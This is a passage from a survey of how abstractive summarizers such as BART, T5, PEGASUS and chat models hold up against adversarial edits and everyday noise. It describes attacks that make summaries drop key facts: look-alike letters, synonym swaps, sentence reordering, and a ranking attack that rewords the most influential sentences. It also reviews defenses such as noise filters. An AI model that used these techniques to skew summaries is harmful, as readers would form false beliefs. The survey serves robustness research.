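| Word replaced with a synonym | 36.24% | 43.55% | 87.34% | 90.23% | 89.25% |
| Word written in homoglyphs | 16.33% | 17.73% | 36.6% | 64.71% | 32.9% |
| Sentence written in homoglyphs | 11.63% | 18.1% | 37.32% | 67.49% | 28.76% |
| Sentence paraphrased | 13.77% | 26.55% | 83.5% | 87.9% | 75.83% |
| Sentence moved to the end | 20.2% | 15.41% | 28.71% | 34.62% | 16.4% |
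| First document moved to the end | 10.92% | 9.24% | 21.73% | 19.02% | 11.93% |

In the paper's text, BART's three sentence-level figures are matched to different input changes than in its table. The table is more likely to be right, because the text and the table match for the chatbots.

Every change lowered the rate for BART and T5 by at least 39 percentage points, and synonyms had the smallest effect. PEGASUS's rate fell from 82.7% to between 12.1% and 38.61%. On Multi-XScience, BART's rate fell from 73.25% to between 9.23% and 31.07%.

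The chatbots were barely affected by misspellings, but they often left out sentences that contained look-alike letters or had been moved to the end. These results are for models available in early 2024, and newer versions have since replaced all three.

Sample code in Robustsumm's *Attacks Against Text Summarization Models through Lead Bias and Influence Functions* replaces ten different letters with look-alikes wherever they occur in a chosen word. Most readers would notice the Cyrillic "п" that replaces "n".

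### "Shower in pairs"

Thota and Nilizadeh give the example of an article about the soccer World Cup in Russia, which opens with the host city of Samara asking residents to shower in pairs to save water for visiting fans. The original summary began with this request. When they replaced "save" with a version in look-alike letters, the new summary left the request out. It began with the article's next sentence, about the water authorities increasing supplies, and then quoted the utility company on how much water visitors were using.

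Everything in the new summary is in the article, most of it word for word. Nothing in it is false, but a reader would learn only that demand for water had risen, not the main news. The example does not include the name of the model that generated the summaries.

### Problems with the inclusion rate

The percentages in the table depend on how a program decides that a sentence is "in" a summary. Thota and Nilizadeh define exclusion as

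$$\text{exclusion} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i$$

where $N$ is the number of inputs and $m_i$ is 1 if the altered sentences are absent from summary $i$ and 0 if they are present. The inclusion rate is one minus this value. Abstractive summaries rarely repeat a sentence exactly, so the program has to accept some differences in wording. The paper doesn't specify how large a difference it accepts.

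This matters when a model corrects an error. Suppose the input has "Anissa Weiier is brought into court" and the summary has "Anissa Weier appeared in court". The model has corrected the name and kept the fact, which is the best possible response, but a strict comparison with the misspelled sentence would count that sentence as excluded and record a successful attack.

The chatbot results suggest that the program didn't often miss sentences because a model had corrected a single-letter change. Chatbots probably correct most misspellings, yet their inclusion rates hardly changed, so the program must have accepted many corrected sentences. Corrections therefore probably explain little of BART's fall to 17.43%. But the program may have missed matches when the change used look-alike letters (homoglyphs), because a summary in ordinary letters shares few character codes with a sentence written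 in homoglyphs. GPT-3.5's fall from 92.7% to 36.6% could include many summaries that reported the sentence correctly. Comparing each summary with the original sentence instead of the altered one would avoid the problem.

BART's result for paraphrased sentences is also puzzling. A paraphrased opening has no misspellings and is still at the top, so a model with lead bias should use it, but the rate fell to 13.77%. BART may be that sensitive to wording, or it may have taken the same fact from the second article, which covered the same event in different words. In that case, the summary would still contain the information from the altered sentence.

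Moving a sentence or a document raises a different problem, because lead bias predicts that the model will omit text that is no longer at the top, and this omission may not be an error. If the sentence reports the main event, a summary should mention it wherever it appears. If the model had included it only because it came first, the original summary was biased and the new one may be better. Checking whether the human-written summary mentions the same fact would distinguish these cases.

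Two baselines would also help. The first is how often summaries of unchanged inputs include the opening of the last document. If that figure is also around 10%, BART treated the moved document like any other in last place. The second is how often summaries of the reordered inputs include the opening of the new first document. If that figure is about 87%, BART is using that opening in place of the old one.

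A good Multi-XScience summary may not need the first sentence of the paper's own abstract, because the summary is a related-work passage, which discusses other people's research.

Still, moving a document changes none of its words, so the drop from 87.4% to 10.92% is good evidence that position strongly affects BART. The 1,024-token cutoff probably doesn't explain the drop, since the moved opening is at the start of the last document and a cutoff would remove the end first. T5-small's rate fell just as far, although T5 encodes only the distances between tokens, not their absolute positions. It can presumably detect the beginning of the input because nothing comes before it.

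This reading assumes that the experiment followed the paper's description. Robustsumm's list of options, however, describes sentence reordering as shuffling the words in a sentence, and document reordering as shuffling the sentences in a document. If the published figures came from those versions, they reflect the effects of damaged grammar or a lost storyline as well as position.

Thota and Nilizadeh also measured ROUGE-1. BART's score on Multi-News fell from 0.325 to 0.172 after letter deletions, and T5's fell from 0.41 to 0.12 after the first document was moved. Losses this large would mean that much more than one sentence had got worse.

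In a second set of ROUGE scores, for only those summaries that kept the altered sentences, every score is exactly 0.03 lower than the overall score for changes to letters or words, and exactly 0.12 lower for changes to sentences or documents. This holds for all 66 scores, across three models and two datasets. One of them is a score of 0 for T5, which would mean that its summaries had no words in common with the reference. Separate measurements would almost never produce such a pattern, so the ROUGE results are weak evidence, and an independent repeat of the whole experiment would be valuable.

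### Other tests of order

Earlier research found that document order had much smaller effects on quality. *Open Domain Multi-document Summarization* (2022) shuffled the input documents at random and found no significant change in performance for any combination of model and dataset, except on the news dataset WCEP-10. Models trained on that dataset may have learned to give earlier documents more weight.

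This result is hard to reconcile with the ROUGE losses that Thota and Nilizadeh report but compatible with their inclusion rates, because a summary based on another article's opening can score just as well.

Order can also change a summary's conclusion. *Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?* (2023) gave models the same documents in 100 random orders and measured the sentiment of the summaries or, for medical evidence, the treatment effect they reported. Neither should depend on order, but both varied widely for most models, and reordering sometimes reversed the conclusion. GPT-4 varied less than most. Reversing a conclusion is worse than omitting a sentence, because readers of the same evidence would form opposite beliefs.

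*On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization* (2024) found that language models' summaries of long documents were less faithful to the middle of the source than to its beginning and end. A fact's position in the source may therefore affect whether it appears correctly in the summary, as well as whether it appears at all.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, a newer chat model, still favors the first document, but only slightly. In *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, Ma (2025) gave the model 40 sets of three news articles about abortion, one supportive, one neutral and one opposed. The model summarized each set in all six possible orders, with instructions to represent all sides fairly. An article's BERTScore similarity to the summary was 0.021 to 0.038 higher when it came first than when it came second or third. ROUGE-L and the SummaC consistency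 check showed no significant difference. Even a slight preference could matter on a contested subject, but this effect is much smaller than the near-disappearance that Thota and Nilizadeh report.

The most recent models show little position bias when they answer questions. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) placed the document with the answer at five different positions among 20 documents. In English, accuracy varied between positions by at most 2.1 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and 6.8 for Qwen3-1.7B, a much smaller model. Models that reason at length before answering were almost unaffected. The bias could be larger in summarization, because the model has no question to indicate which information is important.

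### Rewording the most important sentences

An attacker doesn't have to rely on the opening to find the sentences that matter. Li and Liu find them by deleting each sentence in turn. If $F$ is the summarizer, $D$ the document and $D_{-i}$ the document without sentence $i$, the importance of that sentence is

$$G_i = \text{ROUGE}(F(D)) - \text{ROUGE}(F(D_{-i}))$$

where ROUGE compares each summary with the reference. If the score falls from 0.45 to 0.30 without the sentence, its importance is 0.15. The attack ranks the sentences by this value, takes the top 20% up to a maximum of five, and rewords them with a paraphrasing model. An XSum article has about 19 sentences on average, so the attack rewords about four and needs 20 summaries to rank them.

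This is a black-box attack, but it requires a reference summary, which an attacker usually won't have. The model's own summary of the original document could probably be used instead.

Li and Liu tested the attack on PEGASUS with 1,000 XSum articles. They compared rewording the sentences with deleting them and with translating them into German and back. They also tried ranking the sentences without PEGASUS, using either TF-IDF or TextRank, which favors sentences that resemble many others in the document. The table shows the loss in ROUGE points.

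| Ranking method | Reworded | Deleted | Translated and back |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEGASUS | 18.4 | 17.8 | 14.3 |
| TF-IDF | 13.3 | 13.2 | 10.3 |
| TextRank | 12.0 | 12.9 | 11.3 |

Which sentences were changed mattered more than whether they were reworded or deleted. Ranking the sentences with PEGASUS added about five points to either method, while the two methods never differed by more than one point.

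Surprisingly, rewording a sentence did as much damage as deleting it. The ranking picks the sentences whose deletion does the most damage, so deletion should have done more than rewording. A good paraphrase also keeps the information, so it should have had very little effect on a model that captures meaning.

There are at least three possible explanations. First, PEGASUS may have failed to pick out important information once it was reworded, which would be a real weakness. Second, the paraphrases may have lost or changed some of the information. Their average similarity to the originals was 72.8 out of 100 on a comparison of word vectors, and Li and Liu report no human check. Third, PEGASUS may have included the information correctly but in the paraphrase's words, which would lower its overlap with the reference. In that case, deletion and rewording would cause similar ROUGE losses, but only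 deletion would make the summary omit the information.

The articles also came from the part of XSum used to fine-tune PEGASUS. If the model had partly memorized their reference summaries, its scores on the unchanged articles would be unusually high, and any change that interfered with that memorization would look harmful.

### The same attack on T5 and BART

Li (2025) extended the experiment in a doctoral thesis, *Adversarial Machine Learning in Generative Models*. Li used the attack on T5, BART and PEGASUS with five datasets, including how-to articles from WikiHow and personal stories from Reddit, and also tested TextFooler, the synonym attack. The table shows losses in ROUGE-1 points.

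| Dataset | T5, sentences reworded | T5, TextFooler | BART, sentences reworded | BART, TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum | 32.01 | 28.51 | 33.14 | 25.48 |
| CNN/DailyMail | 27.43 | 25.12 | 30.87 | 24.58 |
| WikiHow | 26.93 | 24.78 | 29.43 | 24.75 |
| Multi-News | 28.13 | 25.92 | 31.78 | 25.34 |
| Reddit TIFU | 26.92 | 24.31 | 28.78 | 23.67 |

These figures contradict the claim, repeated in the thesis, that replacing words rarely affects summarizers. On T5, TextFooler did about 90% as much damage as rewording whole sentences, and on BART about 80% as much. A fair comparison would also need to show how much of each document TextFooler changed and how well the meaning was preserved.

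The size of the losses is uncertain. For PEGASUS on XSum, one table in the thesis gives a loss of 31.61 points and another repeats the earlier 18.4. The starting scores are also unusually high. Li reports a ROUGE-1 score of 62.11 for BART on CNN/DailyMail, while Lewis and colleagues reported 44.16. Testing on articles the models had seen in training could explain part of this difference.

The thesis includes two examples of PEGASUS inventing details after the attack. One document reports the discovery of a Viking burial site in Scotland. The attack reworded one sentence about the site's contents without changing its facts. The original summary said the find offered insights into Norse history, but the new one said some researchers warned that the site could be cursed. Nothing in either version of the document supports the claim about this warning.

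The other document is about a lake beneath the Antarctic ice. Its paraphrase left out that the lake had probably been isolated for over 15 million years, so it did not fully preserve the meaning. But that omission doesn't justify the new summary's added warning about contamination and unknown dangers, which the document doesn't support. Two selected examples aren't enough to estimate how often PEGASUS invents such details, but invented details are more serious than a low ROUGE score because a reader could easily believe them.

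### A paraphrase test with better controls

Askari, Chhabra and colleagues found much smaller effects in *Assessing LLMs for Zero-shot Abstractive Summarization Through the Lens of Relevance Paraphrasing* (2024). For each sentence of the reference summary, they had the language model Llama 2 paraphrase the most similar sentence in the article. They didn't search for the sentences or paraphrases that would most harm a particular summarizer's performance.

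For a fine-tuned BART, ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 fell by 13% and 34% of their original values on CNN/DailyMail. On XSum, they fell by 3% and 6%. BERTScore, which gives credit for similar meanings, fell by less than 1% on both datasets.

This pattern suggests that much of the ROUGE loss came from wording. CNN/DailyMail summaries stay closer to the article's phrases than XSum summaries do, so BART can lose more overlap when it copies new phrases, even if its summary is accurate. BERTScore only weakly supports this account, because its values often vary little between good and bad summaries.

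PEGASUS lost 3% of its ROUGE-1 score on XSum. If it started near the 47.6 points that Li reports, it lost about 1.4 points, compared with 18.4 in Li and Liu's experiment on the same dataset. Li and Liu reworded more sentences and chose them for their effect on PEGASUS, which should increase the loss. It is unclear whether these choices can account for a thirteenfold difference. Running both methods on the same unseen articles would settle the question.

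Askari and colleagues also included a control that most attack studies lack. With Llama 2 as the summarizer, paraphrasing relevant sentences lowered ROUGE-1 on CNN/DailyMail by 7.1%, while paraphrasing the same number of other sentences lowered it by 1.6%. Summarizing the unchanged articles a second time barely changed Llama 2's average scores. The effect therefore came mainly from which sentences changed, not from chance variation between runs. Such checks are easy to overlook because, as *Reexamining zero-shot summarization* (2026) notes, conventional evaluations use only one summary.

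Human ratings showed no consistent loss of faithfulness after paraphrasing. Students rated summaries by four language models, none of them BART, on two datasets. Average faithfulness fell in four of the eight comparisons, rose in three and stayed the same in one. The instructions explained faithfulness as being "on topic", though, so the students may have overlooked false details in otherwise relevant summaries.

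### Reducing lead bias

Most early remedies for lead bias were for extractive summarizers. Xing, Xiao and Carenini (2021), in *Demoting the Lead Bias in News Summarization via Alternating Adversarial Learning*, trained a summarizer to balance a sentence's position against its content. It relied less on the lead and did better on articles with a different structure, and it performed almost as well as before on ordinary news. In 2024 Thota and Nilizadeh wrote that nobody had studied how to reduce lead bias in abstractive summarizers.

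The choice of training data can help. Chhabra and colleagues advise users to check that important information appears in similar places in the fine-tuning articles and the articles the model will later summarize. A BART model fine-tuned on CNN/DailyMail, for instance, may be a poor choice for reports that put their conclusions at the end. *Leveraging Lead Bias for Zero-shot Abstractive News Summarization* instead uses the lead bias in news for training. It removes the first three sentences of an article and trains a model to write them from the rest. This needs no human-written summaries, and the model can't learn to copy the lead because the lead is missing from the input.

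*A Systematic Evaluation of Positional Bias in Multi-Video Summarization with MLLMs* (2026) lists several newer methods for other tasks, such as changing how a model distributes its attention, varying the order of the inputs, and using prompts that direct attention to neglected parts. Varying the order suits sets of documents that have no natural sequence. A program could summarize three articles in all six orders and keep the statements that recur. Ten articles have more than 3.6 million orders, so the program would have to sample them. Shuffling sentences within one article is riskier, because a sentence that begins with "he" or "the company" may appear to refer to the wrong person or company.

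Reducing lead bias wouldn't protect a model from misspellings. In Thota and Nilizadeh's tests of letter changes, the altered sentence stayed at the top, where lead bias favored it, and BART still usually left it out. A less biased model would also include fewer opening sentences from unchanged articles, so it would score worse on their measure even if its summaries were better.

Training on paraphrased articles might make a model less sensitive to wording. When Li added such articles to PEGASUS's training data, the model's scores improved slightly if the articles made up less than about 30% of the data, but declined above that share. Its resistance to the attack kept increasing up to 40%, the highest share tested. The best share for ordinary summaries may therefore differ from the best share for resisting attacks.

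## Ordinary noise in conversations and extracted text

Documents also contain errors and clutter that aren't meant to cause harm. People mistype messages and repeat themselves, speech-recognition software mishears words, and a program that copies an article from a web page may also copy the links around it. Tests with such noise help estimate how well T5 and BART would do in everyday use.

### Altered conversations

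Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned BART-large, T5-base and PEGASUS-large on three sets of conversations: TweetSumm (customer support on Twitter), TODSum (dialogues written to a scenario) and SAMSum (chats between friends). They then altered the test conversations, guided by a catalog of patterns from thousands of real conversations.

| Noise | What it does to a conversation |
|---|---|
| Typing errors | Swaps letters for their neighbors on the keyboard, drops punctuation, adds spaces |
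| Grammar errors | Drops "a" and "the", makes verbs disagree with their subjects |
| Dialect and word choice | Replaces adjectives with synonyms, changes word endings, imitates African American English by rule |
| Speech errors | Writes "there" for "their", adds fillers such as "um" and "maybe" |
| Greetings and closings | Adds a polite message at the start or end |
| Repetitions | Adds a request to repeat something, then a paraphrase of the earlier message |
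| Delays | Adds a request to wait, a "sure" and a thank-you |
| Split or combined messages | Cuts a message every five words, or joins one person's consecutive messages |

Annotators found the original reference summary still valid for 97.5% of the altered conversations they checked, so the alterations rarely justify a different summary. Some fillers may change the meaning, though. Adding "maybe" to "your refund will arrive on Friday", for example, makes the statement less certain, and the summary should reflect that.

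### How much the summaries changed

The main results are changes in consistency, measured with BERTScore. Higher percentages mean that a model's summaries before and after the change differ more.

| Dataset | BART, edits to single messages | BART, added or rearranged messages | T5, edits to single messages | T5, added or rearranged messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TweetSumm | 17.48% | 16.77% | 17.89% | 17.02% |
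| TODSum | 7.26% | 5.85% | 7.19% | 5.12% |
| SAMSum | 13.06% | 22.05% | 13.58% | 21.18% |

BART and T5 were about equally sensitive. On SAMSum, adding and rearranging messages clearly had more effect than editing single messages, perhaps because the chats are short and a few extra lines make up a larger share of the text.

The TODSum figures are low because its summaries follow a template in which only details such as the restaurant's name vary. Two summaries can therefore share most of their words and still name different restaurants. Gupta and colleagues found large changes in faithfulness on this dataset, but with very wide confidence intervals. For BART and single-message edits, the change was 51.71%, give or take 17.09 points. For T5 and added or rearranged messages, it was 28.13%, give or take 29.91. That interval includes negative values, which this measure can't take, so it's unclear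 from this result whether those messages affected T5's faithfulness. BART's figure is a relative change, not the share of its summaries that became false.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that all edits to single messages matter about equally. Their averages for TweetSumm, which range from 16.81% for speech errors to 24.65% for typing errors with margins of error below one point, only partly support this. In the same table, four saliency values for TweetSumm are identical to four consistency values for SAMSum, so one of the two rows probably contains a copying error.

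Model size made little difference. With single-message edits on TweetSumm, consistency changed by 18.2% for BART-base, which has about a third of BART-large's parameters, and by 19.15% for T5-small. The table repeats both numbers for added and rearranged messages, which again looks like a mistake. ROUGE-L gives a cleaner comparison, with 14.00% for BART-large and 14.18% for BART-base, and 14.72% for T5-base and 14.66% for T5-small. None of these models has more than about 440 million parameters, so the comparison is weak evidence about much larger ones.

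People who compared the summaries found larger differences than BERTScore measured. On a scale converted to percentages, their ratings for TweetSumm ranged from 14.57% for closing remarks to 43.53% for grammar errors. Closing remarks and combined messages mattered least by both measures. Among the added messages, people rated delays as the most disruptive, but greetings were the most disruptive by BERTScore.

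The human ranking is uncertain because few ratings passed quality control. The remaining 514 cover ten kinds of noise on two datasets, or about 26 per combination. Each pair of summaries needed at least three ratings, so a typical percentage is based on at most eight or nine pairs.

### Repeated, early and long messages

In a TweetSumm example, a customer complained about a train, and the original summary included the agent's explanation for the delay. Gupta and colleagues then made one participant ask the other to repeat a different message. The new summary included that message, which the original had left out. The edit added no new information to the conversation, but a company that kept only the new summary might no longer know why the train was late.

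Cross-attention may explain part of this preference for repeated content. Suppose the decoder's query matches two messages equally well, so each gets half the attention weight. If one of them appears twice, three messages share the weight equally, and the repeated content gets two thirds. This is only a guess, because the experiment did not measure attention.

A follow-up test weakens the case that repetition itself causes most of the damage. Gupta and colleagues repeated either the message most relevant to the reference summary or the least relevant one. On TweetSumm, repeating the most relevant message changed BART's score against the reference by 12.40% and T5's by 9.26%. Repeating the least relevant message changed them by 14.53% and 11.46%. Repeating relevant content should do little harm, yet it changed the scores almost as much. The added request to repeat may have caused some of the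 change, and some may be improvement, since the measure counts improvements as changes.

The evidence for lead bias is better. In customer support, the first message usually states the problem, and an added greeting pushes it to second. Adding greetings changed TweetSumm summaries by 20.01%, while adding closing remarks changed them by 9.80%. On SAMSum, the figures were 32.89% and 16.29%. Greetings and closing remarks are both short and contain little information, so their position probably accounts for much of the difference.

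Gupta and colleagues also infer that models prefer long messages, because splitting messages changed TweetSumm summaries by 16.71% and combining them by only 6.77%. But splitting alters the input more than combining does. It cuts a message every five words, which breaks sentences in the middle, while combining affects only consecutive messages from the same person.

### Models without fine-tuning

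Gupta and colleagues gave the TweetSumm conversations to two models that had never trained on that dataset. FLAN-T5 is a version of T5 trained to follow written instructions, and DIAL-BART0 is a BART model with similar training on dialogue tasks. Editing single messages changed DIAL-BART0's summaries by 30.37% and FLAN-T5's by 38.23%. Adding or rearranging messages changed DIAL-BART0's summaries by 34.30% and FLAN-T5's by 44.12%. Greetings alone changed FLAN-T5's summaries by 60.10%, three times the average for the fine-tuned models.

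Some of this gap may reflect style. Fine-tuning on TweetSumm teaches a model one way to write such summaries, so its summaries of the same conversation tend to share words, while a model without that training has more ways to express the same facts. Scores from SummaC, an automatic check for factual consistency, fit this explanation. After edits to single messages, they changed by 3.37% for the fine-tuned BART, 4.55% for DIAL-BART0 and 5.95% for FLAN-T5. Llama 2, a larger chat model, is an exception, with a change of 18.06%.

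However, SummaC may miss errors in summaries of conversations. *SAUCE* (Sung, Kandula and colleagues, 2026) tested it on summaries of Spanish phone calls. One version of SummaC gave average scores of 0.64 to normal summaries and 0.60 to strings of gibberish. The small score changes for FLAN-T5 and DIAL-BART0 are therefore weak evidence that their summaries stayed accurate.

### Training on altered conversations

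To test a defense, Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned BART on TweetSumm again after adding noise to between 5% and 50% of the training conversations. They trained each version on one kind of noise and tested it on the same kind. The best share of noisy conversations was about 40% for typing errors, 45% for dialect and word choice, 30% for split messages, 15% for greetings and 5% for repetitions.

These results are hard to apply because a real support line receives all these kinds of noise together. Gupta and colleagues also trained a single model on several kinds but don't report how well it did. The best shares could also be partly due to chance, since each is the lowest point on an uneven curve. Repeating the training several times would show whether the low points stay in the same place.

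The researchers give two different verdicts on training with altered data. When discussing the test, they write that it brought no consistent gains, but in their conclusion they write that it made the models more robust. The more cautious verdict fits the uneven curves better. Both verdicts are based on the models' consistency rather than their accuracy.

Training may help more when the errors closely imitate those of a particular system. *MEDSAGE* (2024) used language models to write medical dialogues with errors like those of speech-recognition software. Adding these dialogues to the training data improved summarizers by up to 16% on noisy test dialogues. This approach avoids having to guess which errors will occur.

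Another option is to clean a conversation before summarizing it. A program can easily remove standard greetings, but removing a repeated message may lose a detail that the original lacked. Gupta and colleagues also warn that using a language model for cleaning would add a delay and that the model might invent facts.

### Clutter in extracted text

Chat noise mostly damages or repeats what people wrote, while text extraction often inserts material unrelated to the document. In *Improving the Robustness of Summarization Models by Detecting and Removing Input Noise*, Krishna, Zhao and colleagues (2022) inserted four kinds of clutter between sentences: lines of Python code, emojis, web addresses and random sentences from the web. They tested three sizes of PEGASUS on XSum, CNN/DailyMail, SAMSum and Reddit posts. They did not test T5 or BART, which have a similar encoder-decoder design but different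 pre-training.

At the highest setting, half of the tokens in the input were clutter. Krishna and colleagues used only documents that fit within the model's input limit even with the clutter added, so their results can't be due to a cutoff, unlike some of the damage in the experiment with invisible characters. The table shows ROUGE-1 scores at that setting, including scores after filtering meant to remove the clutter.

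| Dataset and model size | Clutter | Clean text | With clutter | After filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum, small | Code | 43.35 | 31.54 | 38.72 |
| XSum, small | Emojis | 43.35 | 31.79 | 42.94 |
| XSum, large | Code | 48.92 | 47.53 | 48.55 |
| SAMSum, large | Random sentences | 53.50 | 42.22 | 50.40 |
| CNN/DailyMail, small | Code | 44.50 | 36.74 | 33.64 |
| CNN/DailyMail, large | Web addresses | 46.20 | 44.89 | 45.34 |

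The largest loss was nearly 12 points, for the small model when code was added to XSum inputs. The large model lost less than 1.5 points on the same test. With random sentences added to SAMSum chats, however, the large model lost slightly more than the small one (11.28 points versus 10.75).

Some of the resulting summaries were useless rather than false. One article reported falls in British industrial and construction output. After Krishna and colleagues inserted web addresses into it, PEGASUS replaced its summary of these falls with a generic introduction to highlights from the latest economic data. A reader would notice that the new summary contains no news.

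Other failures came from the training data. When the XSum articles contained code, the middle-sized model summarized 62 of them as "All images are copyrighted.", compared with 7 when the articles were clean. That sentence was the reference summary for 39 training articles, presumably because of errors in collecting the data. Krishna and colleagues suggest that when a model can't interpret its input, it may default to sentences that were common in training.

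Clutter can distort the encoder states of the real words around it, and it can also draw the decoder's attention. To separate the two effects, Krishna and colleagues ran the encoder on the whole input and then deleted the clutter's states before the decoder could use them. This recovered only part of the lost summary quality on XSum articles and SAMSum chats, so both effects seem to matter there. The deletion didn't help on CNN/DailyMail, and it made summaries of Reddit posts worse for two kinds of clutter.

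### A filter that needs no examples of noise

The filter looks for sentences that would be unusual in the documents the summarizer trained on. It averages the final encoder vectors of a sentence's tokens into one vector $z$ and computes

$$S(z) = (z-\mu)^{T}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu) - (z-\mu_0)^{T}\Sigma_0^{-1}(z-\mu_0)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average vector for sentences in the training documents, and $\Sigma$ describes how those vectors vary. Likewise, $\mu_0$ and $\Sigma_0$ describe sentences from general web text. Each term is a squared distance adjusted for that variation, so a high score means that the sentence is closer to general web text than to the training documents.

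As an invented example, suppose each sentence is represented by one number. News sentences have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and web sentences have an average of 2 and a variance of 4. A sentence at 0.5 scores $0.25 - 0.56 = -0.31$, which is normal for news. A sentence at 4 scores $16 - 1 = 15$, so the filter would probably remove it.

Krishna and colleagues set the limit so that 99% of sentences in clean documents fall below it. The method requires access to the encoder, but no examples of the noise and no further training of the summarizer. The encoder has to run again after the filter removes the suspicious sentences, because the noise has already affected its representations of the real ones.

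The filter's best recovery was about 11 points, for emojis in XSum articles. It recovered more than half of the loss in nine of the 16 combinations of dataset and noise. On CNN/DailyMail with code as the noise, it lowered the small model's score by another 3 points.

The main risk is removing real sentences. Even in a clean article, 1% of sentences are above the limit and would be removed. If they are spread evenly, an article of 40 sentences has a 33% chance of losing at least one. In a separate comparison of limits, Krishna and colleagues found that summaries usually got worse when less than about 70% of the removed text was noise, even if the filter caught nearly all the noise.

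### Whether the filter would stop an attack

Krishna and colleagues tested only random clutter, not deliberate changes. The filter can catch some fluent text. A word from a web sentence inserted from an unrelated page scored higher than a word from the original document about 91% of the time. But an attacker could write a false sentence in the article's style, and it would probably score about the same as the sentences around it.

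Replacing one word should be even harder to detect. When SummAttacker changed "government" to "party" in the sentence about Barack Obama, the sentence still read like ordinary political news. The filter measures whether a sentence resembles the training documents, not whether it is true or matches an earlier version. Moving a sentence would probably change its score little, because the words stay the same.

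Look-alike letters and heavy misspelling are more likely to push a sentence over the filter's limit, but deleting the sentence could help the attacker. Thota and Nilizadeh altered opening sentences to keep them out of the summary, and deleting those sentences would have the same effect. An attacker might even damage a sentence on purpose to get it deleted. Repairing the sentence or showing it to a person would be safer.

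### Fluent errors in transcripts

Speech recognition produces fluent errors even when no one is attacking the system. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026) reports that just over 25% of the wrong words in its data changed the meaning but still made sense and were plausible interpretations of the speech. A filter that looks for odd text would probably miss many of these. People may miss them too, since some errors in that study escaped the first rounds of human review.

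In *Measuring the Effect of Transcription Noise on Downstream Language Understanding Tasks*, Shapira, Chazan and Cohen (2025) give an example of how a speech recognizer might turn "The train from Boston is leaving on time" into "The train to Austin is leading again". They converted meeting transcripts to speech, added echo and office sounds, and transcribed the recordings again. Four language models, including GPT-4o-mini, then summarized the new transcripts.

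Summary quality didn't fall significantly until the word error rate reached about 20%. This rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. The threshold ranged from 7% to 30% across models. The test used only 35 meetings, so it could have missed smaller losses in quality. GPT-4o-mini, one of the four summarizers, also judged the summaries, and it rated overall quality instead of checking each fact.

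Shapira and colleagues also corrected one kind of word at a time. For three of the four models, correcting names brought the largest gain per corrected word. A wrong name can change who a summary is about, while a wrong adverb often has no effect on the summary.

In medicine, a much smaller rise in errors can matter. In *Beyond WER*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026) added background noise to 272 simulated medical consultations and had a large language model write structured notes from the transcripts. Mild office, cafeteria and traffic noise raised the word error rate only from 16.54% to 17.25%, but the share of unsafe notes doubled from 13.60% to 27.21%. A language model judged the notes' safety against facts that doctors had checked.

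In the examples, changing a few words alters what the patient reported. In one, a patient who could climb "3 or 4 flights of stairs" before feeling breathless became one who could climb only "three or four steps". In others, two hours of pain became two days, and a lost "don't" turned a denied symptom into a reported one. A patient could plausibly have said any of the false versions.

As a defense, Jiang and colleagues required the model to support each important statement with an exact quotation from the transcript, and removed statements that lacked one. With the loudest background noise, the share of unsafe notes fell from 40.44% to 33.46%. The quotation check can catch details that the model invents, but not errors already in the transcript, because a quotation with an incorrect "two days" would still match.

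Sung and colleagues found a different kind of loss in summaries of phone calls in Arabic, Mandarin, Russian and Spanish. GPT-4o summarized each call from three English versions: a human translation, a machine translation, and a machine translation of a machine transcript. The share of important facts that the summaries covered fell by 13% for Mandarin and 40% for Arabic from the human translation to the fully automatic version, with Russian and Spanish in between. The summaries also became more general, much as PEGASUS had replaced economic figures with a vague promise of highlights.

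Measured accuracy fell by only two to four percentage points, but the measure is probably too lenient. In a separate test, the same method accepted about 60% of statements that the conversation didn't support. In one published error, from a family's call, Ernesto has bought a car and is learning to drive, but the summary based on the machine transcript describes him as still planning to buy one.

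### Scanned documents

Software that reads scanned pages can do even more damage. *When Harness Beats Scale, and When Reading Beats Both* (2026) tests question answering, not summarization, on deliberately degraded pages. The answer score fell from 0.825 to 0.244 when a standard text-recognition program read the pages, but only to 0.756 when a model that works directly with images read them. With the standard program, the score was even lower on real scans, at 0.176, so artificial damage may understate the problem.

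Recognition software can also give a confidence score for each word. *Making History Readable* (2024) describes a project that summarizes old handwritten letters. Its software read "hand" as "fund" with 66.79% confidence, so the project sets a minimum confidence and corrects the text before a language model summarizes it. These scores can expose a misread word even when the sentence looks normal, but they wouldn't help against a synonym someone had typed into the document, because the software would have read that word correctly.

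## From a changed summary to a false one

Most perturbation experiments on T5 and BART measure how much a summary changes. A changed summary misleads a reader only if it creates a false belief, either by stating something untrue or by leaving out something that matters.

### Five ways to mislead

Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, sorted summarizers' factual errors into types and illustrated them with a short text. In the text, the FDA, the US drug regulator, approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, five years after the first outbreak. Scientists had to sequence the virus's DNA, identify possible vaccines and complete successful trials. They think a COVID-19 vaccine is unlikely to be ready that year, although trials have started.

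The table gives five bad summaries of this text. The three false ones are based on Pagnoni and colleagues' examples, and the two accurate ones are invented.

| Problem | Summary | Does the text support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong subject | The FDA approved the COVID-19 vaccine in 2019. | No |
| Reversed claim | The FDA rejected the Ebola vaccine in 2019. | No |
| Unsupported detail | China has already started clinical trials of the COVID-19 vaccine. | No |
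| Main point omitted | Clinical trials of a COVID-19 vaccine have started. | Yes |
| Minor point stressed | Scientists had to sequence the DNA of Ebola. | Yes |

After the change from "government" to "party", BART's headline was about "gop" policies, which is the wrong subject. The World Cup summary that leaves out the request to shower in pairs is missing the main point.

These problems also occur without any attack. Pagnoni and colleagues had three crowdworkers judge each sentence in summaries of 250 CNN/DailyMail articles, and found at least one factual error in 27% of BART's summaries. On XSum, where they didn't test BART, 92% of the summaries by four other models had errors, most often a detail from outside the article or a wrong name.

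### Accurate statements and false impressions

Extractive summarizers only copy text from the source, so they can't add a new name or number, but their summaries can still mislead. In *Extractive is not Faithful*, Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022) examined 1,600 summaries of 100 CNN/DailyMail articles from 16 extractive systems and found a problem in 30.3% of the summaries.

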